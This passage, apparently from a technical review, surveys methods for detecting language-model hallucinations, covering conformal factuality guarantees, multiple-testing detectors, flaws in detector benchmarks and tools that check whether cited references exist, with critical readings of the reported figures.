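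More recent figures suggest a large improvement, at least for one model. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a 4.2% rate for Google's then unreleased model on version 1.1 of the benchmark, dated November 7. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the figure is right and uses the definition above, the model gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions. The 4.2% figure is provisional because published figures for this model conflict.

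A low rate means fewer fabrications reach the user, but it doesn't show how detectable the remaining ones are. The benchmark counts a wrong answer the same way whether the model gave it a probability of 0.3 or 0.99, and whether or not the model would repeat it. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure could have a higher proportion of confident fabrications among its remaining errors, because abstaining removes the uncertain ones.

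## What a flag guarantees: thresholds, error control and the reliability of detector benchmarks

A detector's score becomes a flag only when someone chooses a threshold. The obvious way is to try several thresholds on answers that people have already marked as right or wrong, and keep one with an acceptable error rate. That threshold will tend to do slightly worse on new answers, because the developer picked it for doing well on the old ones. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, accounts for this and gives a guarantee about new answers. It works with any language model and any score, good or bad, but it assumes that the new answers resemble the old ones.

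### Deleting claims until the rest are probably true

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied conformal prediction to the claims in a model's answer. Their method splits an answer into claims, gives each claim a confidence score, deletes the claims that score too low and merges the rest into a shorter answer. (A high score here means that a claim is more trustworthy, the reverse of an outlier score.) The user picks an error rate α, and the method guarantees that

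P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

To set the threshold, someone first labels the claims in n answers, the calibration set. For each of these answers, one finds the lowest threshold that would have removed all its false claims. If the method keeps only claims that score above the threshold, this is simply the score of the highest-scoring false claim. One then sorts the n values and takes the one at position

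k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

Suppose there are nine calibration answers, and their highest-scoring false claims have scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The 0 belongs to an answer with no false claims. For α = 0.2, k is 8, so the threshold is 0.6. If a new answer has claims that score 0.95, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.3, the first two stay. For α = 0.1, k is 9, the threshold rises to 0.9, and only the first claim stays. For α = 0.05, k is 10, but there is no tenth value, so the method deletes every claim. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration answers.

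The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the answer comes from the same source as the other nine, its safe threshold is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It is among the eight lowest with probability 8/10, in which case a threshold of 0.6 removes every false claim. Formally, the ten answers must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

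Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 hand-labelled answers from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by how many of five newly sampled answers repeated it, much as SelfCheckGPT does. About a quarter of the original biographies contained no false claims. The method raised that share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. It cut one biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore to his dates, nationality, region and political activism. On Google queries, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

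The guarantee would hold even for random scores, but the threshold would then be so high that the method deleted all or nearly all claims. Confident fabrications, which are false claims with high scores, also raise the threshold. If more than a share α of the calibration answers contain a false claim with the top score, the threshold reaches that score and the method deletes everything. The guarantee therefore covers confident fabrications, but the method deletes true claims along with them.

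It is also only an average over questions and possible calibration sets, so the share of fully correct outputs can be lower with a particular calibration set. With about 25 answers in each calibration set, that share had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Part of that variation probably comes from testing on only 25 answers.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. A system that returns nothing for 40% of questions and a fully correct answer for two thirds of the rest therefore meets an 80% guarantee. For this reason, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, also report how often any claims remain after filtering, how often the non-empty answers are correct, and whether they still contain enough to answer the question. They tested open models that received a reference text with each question,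 and found that the outputs were often of little use when the guaranteed level was high. Small entailment models scored the claims at least as well as language models that stated their confidence, and used less than a hundredth of the computation.

Deleting claims one by one can also break a chain of reasoning, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to such chains.

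### New topics and new settings

The guarantee applies to questions like those used for calibration, so a change of topic can break it without any visible sign. Suppose a developer calibrates the method on biographies of obscure people. The model invents different details in each sample, so false claims get low scores and a threshold of 0.6 removes most of them. Users then ask about popular misconceptions, which the model repeats in every sample. These false claims get the top score and pass the threshold. If half of the answers contain one, at most half can be fully correct, although the developer promised 80%.

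Chen and colleagues tested this and found that the guarantee failed when the questions changed or distracting material was added. It can also fail on the same task if the model's settings change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied only the sampling temperature and the quantization (the numerical precision of the stored weights) of eight small models. Tests that kept the same settings for calibration and use substantially overstated the method's reliability when the settings differed. A developer who compresses a model to save memory should therefore calibrate again.

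Some methods, such as *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), try to correct for a change of subject. Any such correction needs some information about how the new questions differ from the old ones. The safest remedy is to label some answers on the new topic, though automatic detection was meant to avoid that work.

### Combining several scores

A calibration set can also limit false positives. For this purpose it contains only correct answers. The conformal p-value of a new answer is

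p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (1 + n)

where a high score again means a suspect answer. If 4 of 99 correct answers score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/100. Provided that the correct answers are exchangeable, a detector that flags every answer with p ≤ 0.05 will flag at most 5% of them.

With several scores this gets harder. A detector that checks four scores and flags an answer whenever any p-value is at most 0.1 could have a false-positive rate of up to 40%. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, adapt a standard procedure for testing many hypotheses at once. They sort the K p-values and flag the answer if, for any j, the j-th smallest is at most

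(j / K) × α / ((1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K))

where ε is a safety margin for the limited size of the calibration set. With four scores, α = 0.1 and ε close to 0, the limits are about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. An answer with p-values of 0.03, 0.03, 0.035 and 0.2 gets flagged because the third is below 0.036. Three moderately suspicious scores can thus be enough, and so can a single very suspicious one.

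If the calibration set is large enough, the false-positive rate stays below α with high probability. The number of errors the detector catches has no such guarantee, because the calibration set contains only correct answers, which provide no information about how wrong ones score.

Li and colleagues combined semantic entropy with three other measures of disagreement between samples, and tested the combined score on four open models. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught 82% to 91% of the questions labelled as producing hallucinations on TriviaQA, and 57% to 71% on CoQA. It was the best method for only three of the eight pairs of model and dataset, but it was never the worst, and it never trailed the best by more than 4.4 percentage points. A simple measure of word overlap between samples was best for two models on CoQA but worst for all four on TriviaQA. The combined score is useful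 mainly when someone doesn't know which score will work.

These experiments do not test the guarantee, since the researchers adjusted the limits until the false-positive rate was 10%. The labels also favour the method because they partly measure disagreement, as all four scores do. A question counted as safe only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers matched the reference, so a question that the model got right 15 times counted as producing hallucinations.

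### Learning from true statements alone

Even if correct answers are enough to control false positives, a detector usually cannot learn to recognise errors from them alone. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove this in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, and the result holds even with unlimited time and computation.

The setup is a list of possible worlds, each defined by which statements are true in it. An adversary secretly picks one world and shows the detector its true statements one at a time, so that every true statement eventually appears. For any statement, the detector can check whether it is true in a given world on the list and whether the language model would assert it. After each new statement, the detector guesses whether the model ever asserts anything false in the chosen world. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses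 are right.

The difficulty appears in a small example with numbered statements, where only the first n are true in world n and all are true in one further world. The model asserts every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except that one. The adversary repeats statement 1 until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates, which it must eventually do because statement 1 may be the only true one. The adversary then does the same with statement 2, then statement 3, and so on. If this goes on forever, every statement appears, so all are true and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector has guessed infinitely often that it does.

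In general, Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when a learner could work out from true statements alone which world it is in. Learning theorists have known since 1980 that few collections of worlds allow this. A true statement rules out every world in which it is false, but no number of true statements rules out a world that contains all of them and some falsehoods besides. (The paper's own illustration, in which each world consists of the multiples of one whole number, is mistaken. The smallest number in the list identifies that world.)

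The obstacle disappears if the adversary has to list every statement and label it true or false. The detector then only needs to check whether the model asserts any statement labelled false. If the model hallucinates at all, one of its falsehoods will eventually appear in the list.

Neither result settles much about detectors in use. The theorem concerns whether a model ever errs, whereas a fact-checker wants to know whether one particular claim is wrong. No one has an endless list of labelled statements, either. The theorem also treats the model as a set of statements without probabilities, which leaves out the evidence that semantic entropy relies on. For practical purposes, the results suggest only that examples of errors contain information that no amount of correct text can replace.

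### Scores that depend on bad labels

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. Li and colleagues, like many others, labelled answers with ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is the city of Paris", the score is 0.2. That is below the usual cutoff of 0.3, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "1 October 1998" and the model answers "1 October 1989", the score is 0.67 and the wrong answer counts as correct. Valjakka and colleagues found cutoffs of both 0.3 and 0.5 in well-known papers, and others used different similarity measures, so two AUROCs on the same questions may be based on different sets of errors.

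Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, replaced these labels with GPT-4o-mini's judgments of whether each answer was correct. They first had three people check 200 answers, chosen to include many on which GPT-4o-mini and ROUGE-L disagreed. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o-mini marked. Both methods would presumably have done better on a random sample.

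They then recomputed the AUROCs of existing detectors. The table shows averages over three sets of questions. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal vectors vary across several answers.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, word overlap | Llama-3.1-8B, judge | Mistral-7B, word overlap | Mistral-7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
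| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Eigenscore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Eigenscore looks better than semantic entropy for both models with word-overlap labels, but is clearly worse with the judge's labels. The largest fall was for perplexity with Mistral on Google queries, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, which is relative to the lower value. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. The paper's title also fits the Mistral results better than the Llama results, because three of Llama's four scores in the table rose.

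Much of the distortion comes from length. Answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the ROUGE-L cutoff, whether or not they were right, so any score that rises with length looked like a good detector. When the researchers repeated the sentences of Mistral's answers four times, which doesn't affect whether the answers are true, an AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Even with the judge's labels, answer length is a surprisingly good signal, because wrong answers do tend to be longer. A new detector should at least outperform it. The average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of about 0.72 for both models when the prompt included five worked examples, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy in the same tests.

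### Benchmarks that contain the answer

Some benchmarks have a more basic flaw, which is that they place both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six benchmarks and found this flaw in four of the six benchmarks. A detector that reads the model's internal state can then pick up differences in wording that are unrelated to what the model knows. To measure this, the researchers built a baseline that compares only the text of the answers, without using the language model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, 0.89 on legal questions, and about 0.7 on medical questions and TruthfulQA.

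One of their own detectors, DRIFT, shows how much this can inflate a result. It is a classifier trained on labelled answers to detect errors from changes in the model's internal vectors between its upper layers. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 in the usual format but 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

On HaluBench, where the prompt does not contain the answers, DRIFT and the simpler 2023 classifier SAPLMA both reached an AUROC of 0.91 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while SelfCheckGPT reached 0.54. DRIFT and SAPLMA both learned from labelled errors, which fits what Karbasi and colleagues' theorem suggests. But the baseline still reached 0.77 on HaluBench in the paper's results table, although the paper's text describes it as no better than chance there. Wording may therefore also explain part of the two detectors' success on this benchmark.

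The sixth benchmark, RAGTruth, consists of answers based on retrieved documents and labeled by human experts. DRIFT and SAPLMA did no better than chance on it, and a version of DRIFT trained on HaluBench had an AUROC of 0.52. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that no method works on RAGTruth and that all score between 0.43 and 0.57. But their table lists 0.78 for a classifier that uses the variation in internal vectors across ten samples, and 0.39 for another method, so it is unclear how hard the benchmark is.

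The same variation-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA, far below chance. The researchers attribute this to the model's internal state varying little when it confidently repeats a myth. If someone had chosen this detector for its result on RAGTruth, most of the answers it flagged on TruthfulQA would have been true.

### Rankings on small models

A developer who wants to run a model on a phone faces the further question of whether results from larger models apply. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, compared four detectors on two models with 3 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, using 200 TriviaQA questions for each:

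| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with five new samples | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.69 | 0.89 |

Semantic entropy ranked last for Llama and first for Qwen. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.80, and Mittal and Mittal conclude that published rankings do not transfer to small models.

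The evidence is thin. Llama answered only 12 of the 200 questions correctly and Qwen only 5, so a single correct answer has a large effect on the AUROC, and the confidence intervals within each column overlap. Four detectors can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance one time in six. The result is a reason to test detectors on the model one intends to use, but it does not establish that rankings generally reverse. Mittal and Mittal themselves describe it as a counterexample.

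*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of the detectors, including semantic entropy, gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.69. These figures pool three subject areas whose hallucination rates differed by a factor of up to 37, so they may partly reflect how the scores vary by subject.

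### Measuring error at a stated risk

A hospital cannot tell from an AUROC, even an accurate one, whether it can keep errors below 5%. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, argue for testing detectors as part of a system that answers when the score is low and abstains when it is high. Such a system can be judged at any threshold by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

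Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a detector scores each answer 0 (likely right) or 1 (likely wrong). It gives a 0 to 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, and a 1 to the rest. Its AUROC is 0.76, close to the average for semantic entropy in the *Nature* study. But 10 of the 70 answers scored 0 are wrong, and no threshold can separate them from the other 60. The error rate among accepted answers therefore can't go below 14% unless the system stops answering.

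Phillips and colleagues found this pattern in practice. When Qwen3-4B answered TriviaQA questions, many right and wrong answers alike had a semantic entropy of zero. With Ministral-8B on biomedical data, the entropy-based scores brought the risk below 15% only when the model answered almost no questions. They set each threshold on separate labelled data to meet a target risk, but for strict targets the actual risk was well above the target. They measure such failures with the target calibration error, the average gap between the target and the actual risk over targets from 5% to 30%.

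Their remedy is to combine entropy with a probe trained to predict correctness. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy alone was better than the probe for Llama and Ministral, the probe was better for Qwen, and the two tied for Gemma. Because the two signals are only moderately correlated, combining them usually improved the trade-off between risk and coverage and also brought the actual risk closer to the target. On a set of hard medical questions, however, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably narrow the gap between actual and target risk. All four models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and gave short answers.

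## Does the cited work exist? Checking references against bibliographic records

Every detector described so far needs the model's token probabilities, its internal states or more of its answers. A reference is easier to check, because it names a document that publishers and libraries should have catalogued. If a model cites a 2019 paper by Lindqvist, anyone can look for that paper, however confident the model was and however often it repeats itself. An existence check tests whether the cited work is real and whether the reference describes it correctly, but not whether the work supports the claim. Because catalogues have gaps and software misreads references, much of the difficulty is in avoiding flagging works that exist.

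### What can be wrong with a reference

The simplest case is a reference to a work that does not exist. Ansari (*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, 2026) sorted 100 fabricated references that the detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and classed 66 as total inventions. One attributed an article about avatars to "John Smith and Jane Doe" and gave volume and page numbers. Two more were unfinished templates, including one for a driving benchmark by "Firstname Lastname and Others".

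Another 27 references combined real and false details. One cited a real paper, MuSR, but left out two of its authors, added someone else and gave a 2023 conference instead of the 2024 one. In four cases the main fault was a working identifier that led to an unrelated paper. A reader who clicks on such a link finds a real article and may not check further. The last case was a plausible title on a topic the apparent author does write about.

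İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls a reference chimeric if each part is plausible and some parts come from real publications, but together they describe a publication that doesn't exist. A reference that gets some details of a real work wrong is different, because a reader can still identify the work. Separating the two takes some judgment, and researchers do it differently. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no matching record and some detail is verifiably made up. Other studies count a reference to a real paper as fake if one author is wrong. Two studies could therefore report very different rates of fake references for the same bibliography.

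Web addresses need their own test, because a link can fail either because the page has disappeared or because it never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't. Across ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 5% to 18% of the cited addresses failed to open, and 3% to 13% had no archived copy. The deep research mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searches in many steps and writes a long report, had the highest rate. Four OpenAI models had no stale links, so every dead address they cited was apparently invented, although each model supplied only 300 to 400 addresses. Rao and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds,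 but the archive doesn't hold every page that ever existed, which pushes the figures up.

### Ordinary errors

People got references wrong long before language models did. *GhostCite* (2026) cites Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate that authors copy a substantial share of their citations from other papers without consulting the original, which spreads misprints. Times Higher Education reports that the reference managers EndNote, Mendeley, RefWorks and Zotero also produce errors, particularly in references imported from web pages. İlter found a *Nature* feature attributed to "Jo, A.", apparently a garbled form of its illustrator's name, Jońca.

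An ordinary error usually leaves the work identifiable and has a mundane cause, such as a misprint or a preprint whose title later changed. Fabrications also tend to cluster. When İlter checked the bibliographies of 50 survey papers about language models, 11 of the 13 fabricated references came from two papers, and the same invented co-authors appeared in more than one entry. These signs don't prove how a particular reference arose, because an author who reconstructs a bibliography from memory could also produce a chimera.

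### The steps of an existence check

Tools differ in detail, but most of them follow a procedure like this:

1. Split the reference into title, authors, venue, year and any identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication).
2. Look up the identifier and compare the title registered for it with the cited title.
3. If this doesn't confirm the reference, search for the title in several databases. The usual ones are Crossref, where publishers register DOIs and bibliographic details, OpenAlex, an open index that also covers works without a Crossref DOI, and Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine.
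4. Compare the cited title with the best results, allowing for small differences.
5. Compare the authors, venue and year.
6. Give a verdict, and keep "searched and not found" separate from "could not search".

Exact title matching would fail on every misprint, so tools measure similarity. One common measure counts the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, divides by the length of the longer title and subtracts the result from 1. A 60-character title with three wrong characters scores 0.95. İlter accepts a match at 0.85 or higher. A long title can pass this threshold even if one important word is different, so İlter also requires every substantive word of the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record.

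Many tools then combine the fields into one score. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, uses

score = 0.6 × title + 0.2 × authors + 0.2 × year

where each part runs from 0 to 100. The title part is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of different words in both together. A score of at least 80 confirms the reference, 65 to 79 makes it probable, and anything lower counts as no match.

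One of İlter's chimeric references shows what this formula rewards. It attributes "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases" (*Patterns*, 2022) to Schramowski, Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen. Its DOI has the correct format for *Patterns* but can't lead to the cited article, which doesn't exist. The nearest real work is "Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases of what is right ...", published the same year in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Its five authors include Schramowski, Cigdem Turan and Nico Andersen.

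Suppose the title search finds this real work. The cited title has 7 words and the real one has 15, counting hyphenated words as one. They share four of their 18 distinct words ("large", "language", "models" and "biases"), so the title score is 4/18, or 22%. All three surnames and the year match. The total score is 0.6 × 22 + 20 + 20, or about 53, which is too low to pass.

But 40 of those 53 points come from the surnames and the year. The two wrong first names don't lower the score because the comparison uses only surnames, and the formula ignores the journal. With the correct title, the reference would score 100 despite its wrong journal, wrong DOI and two wrong first names. A reference with a real title, the right year and entirely invented authors would score 80, the minimum to count as confirmed.

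The search may also fail to find the real work. Of the nine chimeric references in İlter's sample, five had titles so altered that the search found no record to compare their authors against. Two others had the correct identifier of the work they distorted, so looking up the identifier seemed to confirm them.

### How well the tools perform

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, ranging from wrong DOIs to works they could not trace.

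| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The best tools miss very few bad references but also flag about half of the good ones. HalRef flagged 73% of the bad references and 75% of the good ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in this sample. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from a single document, but this many false positives are unlikely to be due to chance. Badalova and Mayr attribute them to errors in reading PDFs, sensitivity to formatting and gaps in the databases.

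HalluCiteChecker's low catch rate is partly due to its design. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) built it for peer reviewers, who are often not allowed to upload confidential manuscripts or use generative AI. It runs offline on a laptop and checks titles against local copies of three databases: arXiv, DBLP (computer science) and the ACL Anthology (language technology). A genuine article from a medical journal will probably be missing from all three. Sakai and colleagues compare only titles because references often abbreviate author and venue names, so a real title with invented authors passes.

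Authors turn out to be the better evidence of fabrication. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested the reference checker on the website AtomGPT with the same 100 NeurIPS references that Ansari had sorted. A language model extracts the fields, Semantic Scholar supplies candidates, and the tool computes

S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue

It labels a reference "verified" at a score of 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60. The 100 fabrications had an average title similarity of 62 to the nearest real paper but an average author similarity of only 8. This suggests that titles are useful for finding a candidate and authors for detecting fabrications, yet the formula gives titles more than twice as much weight as authors.

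The tool labelled 66 references likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified, so it caught 94% if "partial" counts as a detection and 66% if it doesn't. Some misses occurred because the tool uses the title score in place of the author or venue score when it can't extract that field. A fabrication with an exactly matching title, one matching author out of three and no readable venue gets 60 + 8.3 + 15 = 83.3 and passes. Two of the six misses had this score. Because the test contained no genuine references, a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

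Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *CiteAudit*, with 6,475 real references and 2,967 fake ones. They made 2,500 of the fakes from real references by replacing a technical term in the title, adding or removing an author, or changing the venue, year or DOI. The other 467 are errors from real manuscripts. "Fake" therefore includes real works with a single wrong detail. In their own tool, one language model reads the PDF and another compares the reference fields with web search results. The tool checks Google Scholar only if the web results are inconclusive. The table compares the tool with GPTZero and three general-purpose models.

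| Checker | Altered set: fakes caught | Altered set: real ones flagged | Manuscripts: fakes caught | Manuscripts: real ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own tool | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |

Shi and colleagues argue that their altered references resemble real-world errors, because GPTZero caught the same share of both. That comparison leaves out real references, which the tools wrongly flagged much more often in the manuscripts. GPTZero's false positive rate was 17% in the altered set and 47% in the manuscripts, and GPT-5.2's rose from zero to nearly half. The real references in the altered set came from clean database entries, so they are a poor guide to how often the tools will wrongly flag references in an author's own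 bibliography.

CiteAudit's tool did well on both sets, but one shortcut in its design looks risky. The tool immediately accepts a reference if its numerical representation is similar enough to that of a previously verified reference, and a copy with one changed author might well pass. A 5% false-positive rate is also high when fabrications are rare. If one reference in 100 is fake, the tool will catch it 95% of the time but also flag about five real ones, so only about one flag in six will be right.

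Teachers may not need special software to catch references to nonexistent works. In *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, Ali and Elawady (2026) gave two ordinary chatbots 100 references from student dissertations, 10 of them nonexistent and 10 with corrupted details. Claude Sonnet 5 found all ten nonexistent works, and Gemini Flash 3.5 found all but one, whose title closely resembled that of a real publication. Both were worse at spotting the corrupted details. The paper does not report how many of the 80 good references the chatbots wrongly flagged, which is the most important figure, judging by the other tests.

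### When the checker is wrong

A single programming error can make many real citations look fabricated. In January 2026, İlter reported in the first version of a paper that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers led to no existing work. İlter rechecked the result after a reader's question, and in November replaced the figure with 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references out of 9,012. None of the 939 citations flagged in the first version was among the 13.

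The first audit read the references from PDF files. Where the PDF software lost a space, a DOI ran together with the text after it. The program looked up the whole string, found nothing and recorded the DOI as invented. It also mistook fragments of tables for references, and it extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, including three of the four that contained fabrications. The second audit read the authors' original source files instead, and never counted a failed query as evidence that a work didn't exist.

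Even then, 326 references needed human review. Of these, 189 were real works, cited correctly or under another version of the title, and 19 were real but missing from the indexes. Another 79 were blog posts, theses, technical reports and similar documents, and 18 were real works whose entries were damaged. The program had classed eight of the 13 fabrications as partial matches, which look like minor errors, because their titles resembled real ones. The 0.14% is approximate because İlter reviewed the cases alone, with an AI assistant's help, and judged 280 of them without an individual search.

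Works in other languages can also be hard to match. If a bibliography translates a title into English and the database has only the original, the two may share no words. Naser warns that results from well-indexed sciences may not carry over to law, the humanities or non-English scholarship, where records are less complete. A sensible checker treats "not found" as a reason to search by hand, especially for theses, workshop papers and other work that the databases cover poorly.

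Conversely, an invented work can look real. If several papers cite it, a search may find it in an index that builds entries from bibliographies. One NeurIPS paper cited a nonexistent 2022 paper called "Neuralrgb-d". Ansari traced the reference to an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected the error. Ansari infers that a language model had learned the false reference from the preprint, but the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it themselves.

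So far there is little sign that models often repeat fabricated references from published papers. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 passages that had been published with a fabricated reference and asked them to supply the missing reference. The models mostly invented new ones. The titles they gave had an average similarity of only 0.34 to those of the published fabrications, and the identifiers almost never matched. However, most of the published fabrications had probably appeared in only one paper each, so the result doesn't rule out that models would learn one that many papers repeat. A publisher's record or a copy of a work is better evidence that it exists than any number of papers that cite it.

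### Checks that need no database

Consistency checks also work on references to some extent. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) proposed asking a model several times who wrote a paper, rather than asking whether the paper exists. If the answers disagree, the paper is probably invented. According to Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, such checks reduced the proportion of accepted references that were false by 20% to 30%. The models of the time were GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose error rates ranged from over 70% to just under 50%.

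Naser's March 2026 audit applies the same idea on a larger scale. Ten models produced 69,557 references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Titles produced by only one model matched a database record in 16.5% of cases, compared with 87.4% for titles produced by two models and 95.6% for those produced by three or more. Repetition within a model was almost as informative. References that a model produced in only one of three runs matched 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it produced at least twice.

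Some of the agreement between models may come from the test's design. In part of the experiment, every model chose from the same list of candidate papers, which would have increased agreement if the comparison includes those answers. The filter also discards real works that only one model cites, so the remaining works will tend to be famous papers.

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of the reference, with 27 features such as the length of the title, the number of authors and whether the year is recent. References without a match had shorter author lists, and 5% of them contained "et al.", compared with 22% of confirmed references. The classifier's AUROC was 0.876, and averaged 0.834 when it was tested on references from a model left out of training. It ranged from 0.92 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.67 for Kimi K2.5.

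All of these figures depend on the strict threshold of 80, which is a serious weakness. Of the references classed as hallucinated in the audit, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. Another language model searched the web for a sample of 75 references in this range and found that 71 were real. More than half of the "hallucinated" references were therefore probably real works that the matching narrowly missed. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the overall hallucination rate from 42% to 17%, and the range across individual models from 11–57% to 9–24%. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise references that are hard to match.

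The audit also does not establish that requests for citations cause fabrication. Naser infers this from the finding that models never cite anything unless asked to, but the prompts in that part of the experiment explicitly told the models not to cite papers, so the result shows only that they followed the instruction.

### How often models invent references now

Topaz and colleagues used a stricter test of fabrication. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, including the 50 whose original reference was fabricated, and removed one reference from each. They then asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply the missing reference without web search. A response counted as fabricated only if its title matched nothing in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar.

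Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabrications. Another 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier, 12.0% named a real paper without one, and in 1.7% the model declined to answer. The average depends heavily on the choice of models. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated 98.4% of its references, while Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated 10.2%. For the five models first released in 2026, the combined fabrication rate was 35.3%.

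Claude Opus 4.8's rate was low largely because it declined 52.1% of the requests. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seldom declined, had a rate of 13.0%. As with AA-Omniscience, the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often a model declines.

A reference can also name a real paper but get its details wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers with working identifiers about equally often, in 78% and 77% of responses, but Opus listed the authors correctly in 79% of those cases and Sonnet in only 29%. Across all models, these references nearly always had the right journal and year, but the author list was right only about half the time. When the list was wrong, typically the first author was correct and the rest were invented. No model got every field right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

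Several of the checks above can fail when a model cites a real paper with invented co-authors. The model may invent different co-authors each time, so Agrawal and colleagues' indirect questions could flag a paper that exists. A tool that compares only titles would accept the reference despite its false authors, and one that relies mainly on authors might report that the real paper is a fabrication.

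### Letting software write the reference

A model with access to a database can still garble a record while copying it. One remedy is to have the model check its own output. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests web addresses and let them correct their answers before finishing. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of the addresses, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. This remedy only works if the model acts on the results. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had just flagged.

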